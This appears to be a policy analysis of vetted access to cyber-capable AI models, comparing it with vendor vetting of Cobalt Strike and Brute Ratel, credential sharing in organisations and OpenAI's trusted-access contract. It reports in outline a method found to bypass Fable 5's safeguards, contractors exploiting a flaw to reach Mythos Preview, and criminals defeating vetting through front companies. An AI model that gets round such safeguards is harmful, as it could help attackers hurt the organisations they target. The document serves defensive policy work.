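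- On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations, but was still working with the government to extend it to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

The 26 June exemption mentioned employees but not contractors, so a foreign contractor at a listed organisation might still have needed a licence, even though contractors sometimes do the security testing.

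Some approved users kept access to an older model throughout. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos could still use Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the government said it feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. But the order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. That method works for users of any nationality, so a nationality rule was a poor remedy. Anthropic later trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access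 to future models. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the diversion risks when he lifted the controls, but neither he nor Anthropic published anything about a new way to check nationality.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

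### Honest users whom the rules exclude

Ownership and nationality rules exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The export order cut off foreign security engineers working lawfully for American companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called that reach unprecedented. Anthropic's ownership rule shuts out a Singapore startup with a Chinese majority shareholder, even if its staff only want to secure their own software. Yet these rules don't stop a front company with a convincing nominee owner or a citizen willing to sell access.

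Anthropic gives a good reason for considering ownership, which is that a parent company can replace a subsidiary's managers or order them to hand over what they know, so the managers' honesty today is only limited protection. The ownership rule also makes a front more expensive and risky to set up, because the excluded firm must find a nominee it trusts. For the most powerful models, it seems reasonable to turn away some honest companies, because there are few applicants and a leak could do serious harm.

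The same reply is much weaker when applied to nationality. A foreign government might put pressure on an engineer's family at home, but if she works at an American bank, the bank still supervises her and can decide what she may use. Within two weeks Lutnick had accepted such an arrangement for Mythos 5 by exempting the foreign employees of organisations the government trusted. It is hard to see what the nationality rule had added at those organisations.

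A developer could also exempt some companies from an ownership rule, such as a subsidiary whose majority owner has no say in its security work and cannot see the results. Someone would have to confirm this separation, which would probably take longer than the two days in which Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access.

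## Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, hacking tools sold only to vetted buyers

Companies that sell attack-simulation software were vetting customers years before AI developers began to. Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel are two of the best-known products, and criminals have obtained both. Because these cases involve vetted buyers, they are a closer comparison for vetted AI access than the resale of ordinary accounts. The main difference is that a buyer of these tools gets a copy of the program, while an approved user of a hosted model gets only permission to use it.

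### What the tools do

Attackers and testers use both tools once they are inside a network. To test an organisation, a red team first gets one of the organisation's computers to run a small program, called a beacon in Cobalt Strike and a badger in Brute Ratel. The program connects to a control server, and the testers use it to watch the machine, run commands and spread to other machines. The organisation learns whether it would have noticed a real intruder.

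Ransomware gangs need the same functions. Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, acknowledges that the product is meant to closely resemble malware. Chetan Nayak, a former red-team tester, released Brute Ratel in December 2020 and designed it to evade security software that monitors computers for suspicious behaviour. In May 2022 somebody submitted a malicious file containing Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus products. All 56 products classified it as harmless, according to Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* (2022).

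A criminal gang could easily afford either tool, so the makers rely on vetting to keep criminals out. Brute Ratel cost $2,500 per user per year in 2022, and Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing* gives a starting price of $3,540.

### How the makers vet buyers

Fortra screens every order and trial request for Cobalt Strike for signs of deception, and considers whether the buyer's location and intended use make sense. US export law covers the software, so Fortra also checks foreign buyers against sanctions lists and reports its foreign sales to the government. Fortra makes the trial version worse at evading defences, and the paid version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates.

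Raphael Mudge, who created Cobalt Strike, described one refusal on the blog of Strategic Cyber, which sold the tool before Fortra did. A small-town police detective had apparently asked for a trial. The company did not doubt the department's identity or location, but it refused because it could not see why a small police force would need the tool. A few days later it received an oddly written reply from a sender named "Minolta Copier". The email address matched a model of networked printer, so the company phoned the department to warn that someone had probably hacked it.

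This request would have passed an identity check, because the police department was real, but it failed on the question about purpose. Mudge chose a successful example, though, and sellers seldom learn about the impostors they approve.

Nayak checked the business and work history of Brute Ratel buyers, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel*. He required an official business email address and accepted payment only by bank transfer, which was meant to show the money came from a legitimate source. He could cancel a licence if the buyer misused it. Someone willing to set up a company could meet most of these requirements.

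### The leaked Brute Ratel licence

Unit 42 reported in July 2022 that attackers were using Brute Ratel. One file, which antivirus products had failed to detect, was disguised as a job applicant's CV. A second file led Unit 42 to a control server that someone apparently ran from a home internet connection in Ukraine. The suspected victims included an Argentinian organisation, an internet television provider and a Mexican textile manufacturer. Unit 42 thought it highly unlikely that these were authorised tests, but did not explain how the attackers had obtained the software.

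Nayak said a customer's disgruntled employee had leaked the licence, according to BleepingComputer's *Hacking groups move from Cobalt Strike to newer Brute Ratel toolkit* (2022). Nayak can tell from Brute Ratel's files whose licence produced them, so he was able to identify the leaked licence and revoke it.

That makes it credible that he found the right customer. But he could not have learned from the identifier which employee was responsible, or whether the customer had sold the licence or a hacker had stolen it. He may have learned this from the customer, who is unnamed in the article. He and the customer both had reason to prefer the story of a rogue employee, because it suggests that the vetting worked and the customer was honest. Unit 42's findings are consistent with his account but do not confirm it.

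One leak may not explain all the misuse. BleepingComputer refers to a single licence, but *Attacker groups adopt new penetration testing tool Brute Ratel*, another article from the time, reports that Nayak said on Twitter he had revoked the misused "licenses", in the plural. Unit 42 found seven more samples, dating back to February 2021, but did not establish that attackers had made all of them.

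### False companies and a paid intermediary

Vitali Kremez, chief executive of the security company AdvIntel, told BleepingComputer that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had created fake American companies to pass Brute Ratel's vetting. In one case, he said, they used the tool in attacks that began with BumbleBee, a program that installs other malware. The article does not name any of the fake companies, and Nayak had not answered BleepingComputer's questions about his vetting.

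The Center for Internet Security repeated the claim but credited BleepingComputer, so it is not an independent source. It added that insiders were selling licences on the dark web, but its example is a tweet about a copy for sale, which does not show that the seller had a licence or was an insider.

Conti's earlier behaviour is stronger evidence for Kremez's claim. In May 2020 the gang tried to buy Sophos security software through a fictitious company called DocSoft, supposedly based in Kyiv, according to Sophos' *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers*. Sophos flagged the account as suspicious.

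Conti's leaked chats suggest that the gang also paid a legitimate company about $30,000 to secretly buy Cobalt Strike for it, on top of about $30,000 for the licence itself (Krebs on Security, 2022). The company acted as a front, though its registration details could all have been true. Checking its owners, as Anthropic now does with AI customers, might not have helped either, since Conti needed only the company's cooperation.

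If that reading of the chats is right, vetting doubled the price and forced Conti to trust an accomplice. This might well deter someone with less money or fewer contacts, though not a successful ransomware gang.

### After the licence check was gone

Revoking licences stopped working as a general remedy in September 2022, when a cracked version of Brute Ratel began to circulate. *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022) reports that someone uploaded a full copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal on 13 September. According to Nayak, a Russian-speaking group called Molecules then produced a version that ran without an activation key. By the end of the month, that version was on several of the busiest criminal forums.

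BushidoToken is the pen name of Will Thomas, who also wrote about the leak for the training organisation SANS. Thomas explains in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground* that Nayak had been able to revoke malicious customers' licences, but that anyone could now bypass the licence check. Nayak blamed the leak on MDSec, a British company with a competing product, but Thomas called the accusation unfounded and disproven. Nobody has publicly identified the uploader.

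Brute Ratel did not replace Cobalt Strike among criminals, though many people expected it to. In *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher found fewer than 20 distinct detections of Brute Ratel in data from Sophos' customers between September 2022 and March 2023, excluding security tests. In the first quarter of 2023 there was one real incident involving Brute Ratel and hundreds involving Cobalt Strike.

Gallagher offers several possible reasons for the low numbers. The copy on VirusTotal let security companies study the tool and improve their detection. Criminals could already get Cobalt Strike for free, and some disliked Brute Ratel's interface. Nayak's later changes may also have prevented further cracks, in which case criminals could have got the newer versions only by buying them through a front company. The data don't show which of these explanations is right, so the low numbers are not good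 evidence that vetting worked. The numbers also exclude attacks that Sophos blocked as generic malware without recognising the tool.

Criminals have continued to use these tools. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intrusion in which the attackers used both Brute Ratel and Cobalt Strike and kept their access for nearly two months.

Some sellers rented out access to Brute Ratel instead of selling a copy. Gallagher found it offered as a service for $2,250 a year plus a $500 set-up fee, while a full copy of a recent version cost $4,000, about $1,000 more than Nayak charged. Much like a relay's customer, a customer of such a service uses the tool through someone else's installation.

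### Unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike

Criminals have been downloading pirated copies of Cobalt Strike since the mid-2010s, according to the UK's National Crime Agency. The agency says the legal version comes with free training guides and videos, so even unskilled criminals can learn to use it. Thomas reports that the source code for version 4.0 appeared on GitHub in November 2020, which made free copies even easier to find.

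Europol (2024) says criminals have stolen older versions of Cobalt Strike only "in rare circumstances". Criminals could still be using those versions very widely, because a single stolen version can be copied any number of times.

In March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and the health-sector body Health-ISAC to disrupt the servers that criminals were using to run cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that the three could notify internet providers and national response teams, who would help take the servers offline. Their case included copyright claims because the criminals had altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code. Microsoft's separate lawsuit over stolen AI keys, filed in 2024, also led to a court order against the infrastructure involved.

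Microsoft linked the ransomware families associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Cobalt Strike may not have been used in all of those attacks.

Taking a server offline cuts the criminals off from the computers they have infected, but they still have the program and can install it on another server. Microsoft said it fully expected them to try to do this.

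Police took similar action in the last week of June 2024, after an investigation that began in 2021. The National Crime Agency led the operation, with partners in six other countries. They identified 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week. These figures count network addresses, so we can't tell from them how many criminals lost their servers or how soon they found new ones.

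### What Fortra's 80% measures

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. Its announcement, *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, does not give the starting or final number. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* adds that the figure refers to copies observed each day, so it measures how many were visibly running on a given day, not how many copies criminals had.

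Faster takedowns alone could produce such a fall. Suppose criminals start ten servers a day, and each stays up for 50 days after Fortra detects it. Fortra would see 500 on any one day. If it cut the delay to ten days, it would see 100, a fall of 80%, even though criminals were still starting ten a day.

Those numbers are invented, but Fortra did speed up its takedowns. The average time between detecting a server and taking it down fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide, though Fortra doesn't give the earlier averages. Faster takedowns hurt criminals because each server is useful for less time. The 80% figure is reasonable evidence of disruption, but it doesn't show that fewer criminals have the software.

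Fortra and its partners also seized more than 200 web domains. Fortra's Bob Erdman told Cybersecurity Dive that these were generally under American jurisdiction, since the partners had worked through American courts. He told ITPro that he expected some criminals to switch to other tools or move to places where Fortra and the police would find it harder to reach them.

Independent data show that Cobalt Strike is still common. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, found that it accounted for two-thirds of the control servers for offensive security tools in 2024. According to the company's *2025 Year in Review*, it remained the most prominent of these tools in 2025, although its share fell as the company expanded its detection coverage. This does not contradict Fortra, because a tool can keep a large share of a shrinking total.

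Daily counts can also jump, so a comparison between two dates could be badly wrong if one of them fell during a surge. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, brief rise in December 2025 on networks that a new company had recently acquired. Censys did not accuse the company of anything.

### Copied software and hosted models

A developer that hosts its model can refuse a user's next request and record what the user asks. Fortra and Nayak gave up both abilities when they delivered a copy of their tools to a buyer.

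| | Copied program | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| After the seller cancels access | A cracked copy keeps working | The server refuses further requests from that account |
| What the seller can see | Usually nothing, unless someone finds a file with a customer identifier | Each request, if the developer retains and reviews it |
| Whom one leak can supply | Anyone who can copy the program | Anyone the account can serve before the developer closes it |
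| What the outsider keeps | The program | The answers, including any working exploits |

MDSec's practice suggests that sellers of hacking tools also value control over where their software runs. According to MDSec's *Nighthawk*, the company does not let prospective customers install trial copies of its tool, because it considers these one of the most likely ways for a product to leak. The few who insist on trying it must use an isolated lab that MDSec runs. Paying customers get their own copy, so MDSec loses this control when it sells the tool, whereas an AI developer can keep it for as long as the customer uses the model.

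Hosting should therefore prevent a repeat of the worst part of Cobalt Strike's history, in which criminals use stolen copies for years while the maker tries to shut down their servers around the world. An AI developer would face that problem only if somebody stole the model itself. But being able to close an account helps little until the developer notices the misuse. One group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks, although Anthropic could have cut off its access at any time.

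The weaknesses in vetting apply almost unchanged to AI access, because they arise before anyone uses the product. Conti's intermediary was a real business, and the request from the hacked printer came from a real police department. AI developers should likewise ask why an applicant needs the level of access it requests and whether its work supports the answer. Asking this would have caught the request from the printer. It might not have caught Conti's intermediary if the business had a plausible use for the tool, so developers also have to monitor what customers do after approval.

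An honest customer can still employ someone who leaks. If Nayak's account is right, he used his identifier to trace the leak to the customer, but only the customer could have found the employee. MDSec tries to identify individual users by making each person download the software through their own account with two-factor login. It doesn't allow downloads with an API key, since someone else might be using the key. An AI developer can check who the user is on every request instead of only at download, which is a considerable advantage unless a whole team shares one key.

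A front organisation is also a worse investment when the model is hosted. Conti could pay for a program and keep it, but someone who pays for access to a hosted model may lose it the next day and have to find another intermediary. That risk should make buyers less willing to pay large sums up front, though it matters less to someone who needs only a few answers.

Misuse of a hosted model is harder for outside defenders to study than a leaked program. When Brute Ratel leaked, security companies could download the copy and learn to detect it. If an outsider uses a vetted model through someone else's account, security companies have no program to examine, and the records are held by the developer or its cloud provider. Other defenders depend on those two companies to notice the unauthorized use and tell them about it.

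## Colleagues and shared tools inside an approved organisation

Vetted access can spread within an organisation that the developer has approved, without being stolen or sold. A security engineer might lend a colleague her login or enter a question for him, or the firm might connect the model to a tool that all its staff can use. Nobody involved need intend any harm.

The access rules below come from vetted programmes. Most of the evidence on why colleagues share accounts comes from hospitals, so it applies only by analogy.

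### Three ways access spreads at work

A colleague who borrows a login sees everything the model writes, and the approved user may never learn what he asked.

A proxy user runs a colleague's request herself, so she sees both the question and the answer. She can therefore refuse to send the question or withhold part of the answer.

An internal tool can widen access much further than a lent login, which usually adds one user. A programmer at the firm gives the tool a credential once, and the tool then attaches that credential to requests from everyone who can open the tool, which can be hundreds of people. The approved users may not know about the arrangement.

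### What the developer approves

In September 2026, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers, it sent one successful applicant an email titled *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The email identified the approved account by an organisation ID, and the approval relaxed the blocks on dual-use security work for that account. A company with several IDs had to apply separately for each. Each approval therefore covered only one organisation ID, but it did not distinguish between the people using that ID.

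The analyst Avivah Litan had made a similar point about ordinary API access in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). She said OpenAI's ID check focused on verifying the organisation, not each user.

Administrators can now limit an approval to part of their organisation. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the company issues a grant to the organisation, and an administrator assigns it to particular workspaces. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an owner turns it on for a group of users or an API project. Neither company lets customers turn on its cyber programme in the default workspace or project. This is sensible, because an organisation's existing software may well be running there.

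A shared tool can also limit vetted access to some of its users. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* describes how the coding tool Cursor handled Anthropic's programme before the October tiers. A customer applied on behalf of one group, such as its security team, and turning on the option changed nothing for other staff.

These controls work less well when software sends the requests. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* allows "approved users or services" to use a key from the enabled project, so an internal tool can legitimately use one. The key identifies the project but not the person using the tool.

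Anthropic's user limits have a similar weakness, because they appear to cover workspace members and administrators but probably not people who use the model through an internal tool. If an organisation exceeds the limit for a higher tier, Anthropic cuts off every workspace until the number falls, so administrators have a strong reason to keep their lists short.

Phasing out API keys won't solve this either. Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to get a short-lived credential. That credential would still identify the program rather than the person using it.

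### An invented firm of 400

Suppose a firm has 400 employees, and OpenAI approves it for Daybreak Blue so that its 12 security staff can analyse malware. The firm already runs an internal chat assistant for everyone. The security team wants to use the assistant too, so an administrator connects it to the approved API project. A programmer then configures it to request reduced refusals on every API call.

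An accountant signs in to the assistant with her work account. The assistant accepts her because all 400 employees may use it, including 388 whom nobody approved for the access. Its server adds the project's key to her question and sends it to OpenAI, which sees one project and confirms that the key belongs to an enabled project. Even the network check that OpenAI uses for GPT-6 Cyber would not help, because every request comes from the firm's own server.

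Most of these employees will never ask anything the standard model would refuse. But the firm has also given access to any employee who holds a grudge, and to anyone who breaks into an employee's account. If each account independently had a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, the yearly chance of at least one would rise from about 11% with 12 accounts to 98% with 400.

OpenAI's contract limits access to personnel with a valid need, so the firm would breach the contract even though every user is an employee. The firm can fix the arrangement in stages.

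| Set-up | Who has the reduced safeguards | What the records show about a request |
|---|---|---|
| One project for everyone | All 400 employees | The project |
| Separate projects | The 12 approved users | The project |
| Separate projects and per-user identifiers | The 12 approved users | The project and a code for the employee |
| The same, with a recorded purpose | The 12 approved users | The project, the code and, in the firm's own log, the reason |

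**Separate projects.** The firm moves the general assistant to an ordinary project and builds a second tool on the approved project, which only the 12 can open. On OpenAI's side, an owner of the API organisation only has to change one setting and wait up to about 15 minutes. Setup was harder in June 2026, when OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* told firms that also served customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for security work. The firm must keep maintaining the second tool and remove people from it when they change jobs.

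The firm could instead keep one assistant and have it request reduced refusals only when one of the 12 is signed in. OpenAI's API lets software choose standard safeguards for a request, so this should work. It would save the staff from switching tools, but one programming mistake could give all 400 the access again.

With **per-user identifiers**, the tool adds a code for each employee to every request, and the firm keeps the list that matches codes to names. If the original assistant had done this, anyone who counted the codes could have noticed far more than 12 users. Adding the codes takes some programming and creates a record of what each employee asked, which the firm has to protect and its staff may dislike. OpenAI would also have to trust the codes, because the firm's own server writes them. If an employee borrowed a colleague's login, the requests would carry the colleague's code.

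**A recorded purpose.** Before each task, the user records which system it concerns, who authorised the work and who asked for it. Recording who asked can expose proxy use, which the other two repairs cannot do. If each of the 12 did five tasks a day and spent two minutes on each entry, the team would spend two hours a day on records. That is 440 hours over 220 working days, or about a quarter of a full-time job.

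Some of that work may already be done. Anthropic requires in-house teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, so a tester could often copy the approval's reference number into the log. The larger problem is that a busy person can write "testing" in every entry. Unless somebody reads a sample of the entries and compares them with the requests, the log will soon be useless.

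Separate projects seem worthwhile for almost any firm, because they remove 388 people with little trouble. Recording a purpose is most justified for work that could do serious damage, such as writing exploits.

### Why hospital staff share passwords

Hospitals have long required each member of staff to use a personal login for patient records. In 2017, *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, by Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, reported how often staff broke this rule. The researchers sent a four-question survey in Hebrew to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical staff. They asked whether anyone had ever shared a password with the respondent, because asking about the respondent's own sharing might have discouraged honest answers.

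Of 299 people who responded, 220 (73.6%) had been given a colleague's password. Among the 171 who estimated how often this had happened, the average was 4.75 times. All 45 residents (doctors training in a speciality) had been given one, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses.

The reasons also differed between groups:

| Group | Had no account but needed the system | Account did not allow the work |
|---|---|---|
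| Students | 77% | 56% |
| Interns | 83% | 69% |
| Nurses | 10% | 15% |

Hassidim and colleagues suggest that students and interns borrow passwords because they change departments often, sometimes weekly, and registration is slow. Senior staff also give them tasks that student and intern accounts do not permit. Nurses have more clearly defined duties, so hospitals can more easily match nurses' permissions to their work.

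The 73.6% figure is uncertain because only 12% of the roughly 2,500 people who saw the survey answered it, and people who had shared passwords may have been more interested in the subject. If none of the others had ever received a shared password, the true figure for the whole group would be about 9%. That extreme is unlikely, but the result depends heavily on who chose to answer.

The survey also covered respondents' whole careers, so a senior doctor might have been remembering something from medical school. It counted people who received passwords, not people who gave them out, and one person could have shared a password with many colleagues. The comparisons of reasons include about 280 people, but only 220 had received a password, so some were apparently giving an opinion about sharing they had not taken part in.

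Still, other studies give reason to take the finding seriously. *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality* found that more than half of the students it surveyed in Spain had used a health professional's password to open patient records. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most of the hospital staff interviewed denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. Those who gave a reason mostly cited a lack of time or available computers.

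Hospitals also have an equivalent of the shared chat assistant. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes research by Hedström and colleagues in two small Swedish hospitals, where staff left the patient registration system logged in so that everybody could use it without asking for a password.

The reasons for sharing probably apply to AI better than the rates of sharing do. Someone who needs Red Team Access may wait more than two weeks for Anthropic's review, while a colleague at the next desk already has it. But programmers usually need an answer less urgently than a doctor who is with a patient.

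Hassidim and colleagues warn that stricter login checks could make matters worse, because staff may leave smart cards out for each other just as they share passwords. They propose letting junior staff use the highest level of access for a single action, with an automatic notice to a senior doctor or security officer. An approved firm could similarly give a colleague access for one task and notify the head of security. The colleague would have less reason to borrow a login, and the firm would know who had used the model.

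### What AI companies have reported

There appears to be no published survey of how often colleagues share AI logins, with or without vetted access. The closest figure is from Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), in which 16% of employees said they had entered passwords or other login details into an AI tool. This shows carelessness with credentials but not sharing between colleagues.

Tech Edition's *Companies struggle to track employees’ use of AI tools at work* reports research by the security company Harmonic on why staff keep using personal AI accounts. One reason was that employer-approved tools were often hard to access. This fits the hospital evidence that people bypass slow official routes, though Harmonic benefits from drawing attention to the problem.

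The best AI evidence is the classifier gap described in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but its May 2025 safeguards plan exempted some users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant only for internal use mistakenly also switched off the blocking on the platforms where outside workers talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

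The setting also turned off logging, so no warning reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out people seeking to make chemical or biological weapons.

This was much like the accountant's use of the chat assistant. The exemption applied to everything sent through a platform, so anyone who could use the platform got it without borrowing a login or asking a favour. The comparison is limited because these workers were contractors for the developer, not staff at an approved customer. The August Risk Report also describes contractors who exploited a flaw to get an API key and reach Mythos Preview, but those contractors knew they were going beyond their assigned work. This appears to be Anthropic's own account of the April incident.

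Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of those from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

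That is fairly reassuring about the harm done, provided Sonnet 5 was good at recognising dangerous questions, but less so about how companies manage exemptions. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that it had similar undiscovered problems. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with this worry and pointed out how long such mistakes tend to last. A customer with fewer security staff than Anthropic could easily overlook one setting in a chat assistant for just as long.

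### Whether an expert's review makes proxy use harmless

Some proxy use looks like ordinary teamwork. For example, a programmer worried about a flaw in the firm's payment page asks a security engineer, who asks the model. The firm chose her for the access, and she can refuse a bad request or leave dangerous details out of her reply. If the firm banned this, some programmers might borrow her login instead, and nobody would review their requests or the model's answers.

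The objection is that vetting covers the purpose as well as the person. When Anthropic set out plans for tiered access in October 2024, it intended to judge both a partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the partner's intended use. This vetting was meant to make up for relaxing the safeguards. An approved user who uses the system for a colleague is as trustworthy as before, but the purpose is now the colleague's, and she may know only what he tells her about it.

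To settle this, the engineer needs to know which system the request concerns, who authorised the work and what her colleague will do with the answer. Reading the request carefully is not enough, as it was not for AppSec Santa's question about the worm.

Proxy use therefore seems harmless when the person with access takes on the task as her own. In the payment page example, she can confirm that the page belongs to the firm, decide what to ask and tell the programmer how to fix the flaw. It would be different if a salesman wanted a working exploit to impress a client. She might find nothing wrong with the wording of his request, but work for customers needs separate approval from Anthropic, and she would be giving the exploit to someone who doesn't need it.

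Anthropic makes a similar distinction for customers. It approves managed services but does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. A firm has more control over its employees than over its customers, so it can reasonably be less strict with employees, but only if it knows they are using the model.

Review also gets worse as the number of requests grows. An engineer who spends five minutes on each of 30 requests a day loses two and a half hours, and she will probably start to skim. OpenAI tells firms to name the person who runs a workflow and the person who reviews it before they start their first one, but a proxy user who checks her own requests does both jobs.

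A colleague who regularly needs the model should usually get their own access. Under Defense Access, an administrator can add them without a new application. The higher tiers restrict who can join, so staff have the most reason to use a colleague's access on those tiers, where the model refuses the least.

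## OpenAI's trusted-access contract and hardware keys

OpenAI contractually forbids organisations from passing on their vetted access, and it requires individual members to log in with hardware keys that cannot be copied. Both measures apply directly to vetted access. There appear to be no published figures on how many leaks either has prevented, so the argument for them is based mostly on how they work.

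### The addendum, clause by clause

In August 2026, organisations applying to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, had to accept a six-clause addendum to their ordinary contract. The addendum's text appears in the application form from that month.

Under the first clause, the organisation promises that its application is correct in all respects. A false answer is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract. The signer confirms the answers only to the best of their knowledge, but the organisation's promise has no such limit, so an innocent mistake by the signer could still put the organisation in breach. The organisation must also report changes, but the clause is inconsistent about which ones, since one sentence mentions material changes and the next treats a failure to report any changed information as a breach. Failing to report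 even a change of office could therefore be a breach, so it is safer to report it.

The second and third clauses allow the organisation to use the models only for defensive, authorised security work by its own personnel. It may analyse malware and plan authorised attacks, but it may not steal credentials or help sanctioned organisations.

Clause 4 restricts sharing of the organisation's ID, its API keys and the individual user IDs that OpenAI has approved. Only personnel with a valid need may have access, and the organisation is responsible for everything anyone does with these credentials. It may not share them with third parties. It also may not share or sell the capabilities behind them without OpenAI's prior written consent. The ban on sharing capabilities covers proxy use, in which someone gives an outsider the model's abilities without handing over a credential. The exception for written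 consent probably applies only to capabilities, given its place in the sentence, though a lawyer could argue that it covers credentials too.

Some of the addendum's restrictions repeat OpenAI's ordinary contract. OpenAI's 2025 Services Agreement limits each user account to one person, so a colleague who borrows a login breaks the ordinary rules, even though the addendum's ban on sharing mentions only third parties. The version for US government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft (2026), also bans customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts.

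The addendum has a stricter reporting rule than the government version of the ordinary contract, which requires prompt notice once the customer becomes aware of unauthorised access. Under the addendum, the customer must give notice immediately, even if it only reasonably suspects unauthorised access. The same rule applies when an approved person uses the model for an unapproved purpose.

Clause 5 lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, including suspension without a refund. OpenAI doesn't have to prove a breach first. The ordinary contract already gave it broad powers, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary that lists preventing harm as one ground for suspension.

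The last clause is an indemnity, a promise to cover what OpenAI has to pay other people because of a customer's violation. The ordinary limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Suppose a firm pays OpenAI $200,000 a year, and one of its testers lends his access to an outsider who breaks into a hospital. If the hospital sues OpenAI and wins $5 million, the firm would owe the full $5 million under the addendum, plus reasonable legal fees. The ordinary limit, which ConductAtlas describes as tied to twelve months of spending, would be $200,000. Many contracts exempt indemnities from their limits anyway, so the difference may be smaller in practice, but the addendum also removes the limit for OpenAI's own claims under it.

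It is less clear whether the indemnity applies when someone steals the firm's credentials. The indemnity covers any use of the credentials that violates the addendum, which a thief never agreed to. But the firm accepted responsibility for all activity on its credentials, so OpenAI could argue that the thief's attacks count as the firm's violation. A firm that had protected its keys well could reasonably object.

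The notice rule can also discourage firms from looking for misuse. A firm that promptly reports an employee's misuse gives OpenAI the evidence it needs to suspend the firm and claim unlimited damages, while a firm that keeps no logs may never suspect anything it would have to report. OpenAI could improve the incentive by promising leniency to customers who report early, but the addendum contains no such promise.

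### The government tier and the newer Daybreak rules

Under extra terms for government access, approved users may work only on an approved government mission or environment, or on infrastructure that a government has confirmed is protected. A defence contractor could use the model to secure a ministry's network, but not to check its own payroll system.

The government terms also forbid resale, proxying and embedding (building the model into another product). They don't define proxying, which could mean using software to forward outsiders' requests or having an employee type them in. The terms separately exclude downstream use by third parties, so they probably forbid both.

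In August, those three words appeared only in the government terms. By November, OpenAI's overview of Daybreak applied the same ban to every tier, at least where the access would go to customers or other outsiders. This may clarify the rules more than change them, since clause 4 already covered most such arrangements. It is unclear whether OpenAI has rewritten the addendum to match. A help page might not bind a customer as firmly as a signed contract, but clause 5 lets OpenAI make continued access depend on new conditions, so a customer would gain little by arguing that the page isn't binding.

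In the newest version of the overview, OpenAI also changed who can apply on an organisation's behalf. Any user can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. This makes it harder for one employee to obtain access in the firm's name without its knowledge, but it does nothing to stop a front organisation, which appoints its own administrator.

### An employee, a consultant and a client

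The table compares how OpenAI and Anthropic would probably treat three people who want to benefit from a hypothetical security company's vetted access.

| Person | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Allowed with a valid need | Allowed, but on the two higher tiers only as a member of the team named in the application |
| Consultant | Unclear, because the addendum doesn't define "personnel" | On the higher tiers, only as a member of that team |
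| Client who receives a finished report | Allowed through the partner programme | Allowed if Anthropic has approved the managed service |

The addendum doesn't define a valid need, so the company has to decide whether a user has one. The decision is easy for an employee whose job is the work the company described in its application. If she moves to sales, her need ends, but her login keeps working until an administrator removes it.

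Consultants are harder to classify. A freelancer who works under the company's direction, on its systems and with his own user ID, looks like personnel. Someone employed by another firm, who would use the access for several customers, looks more like a third party. The government terms mention contractors, but the commercial clauses do not. OpenAI may have meant to exclude contractors from the commercial programme, or it may not have thought the point needed stating. A company that guesses wrong takes on unlimited liability, so it should get OpenAI's answer in writing before it creates the account.

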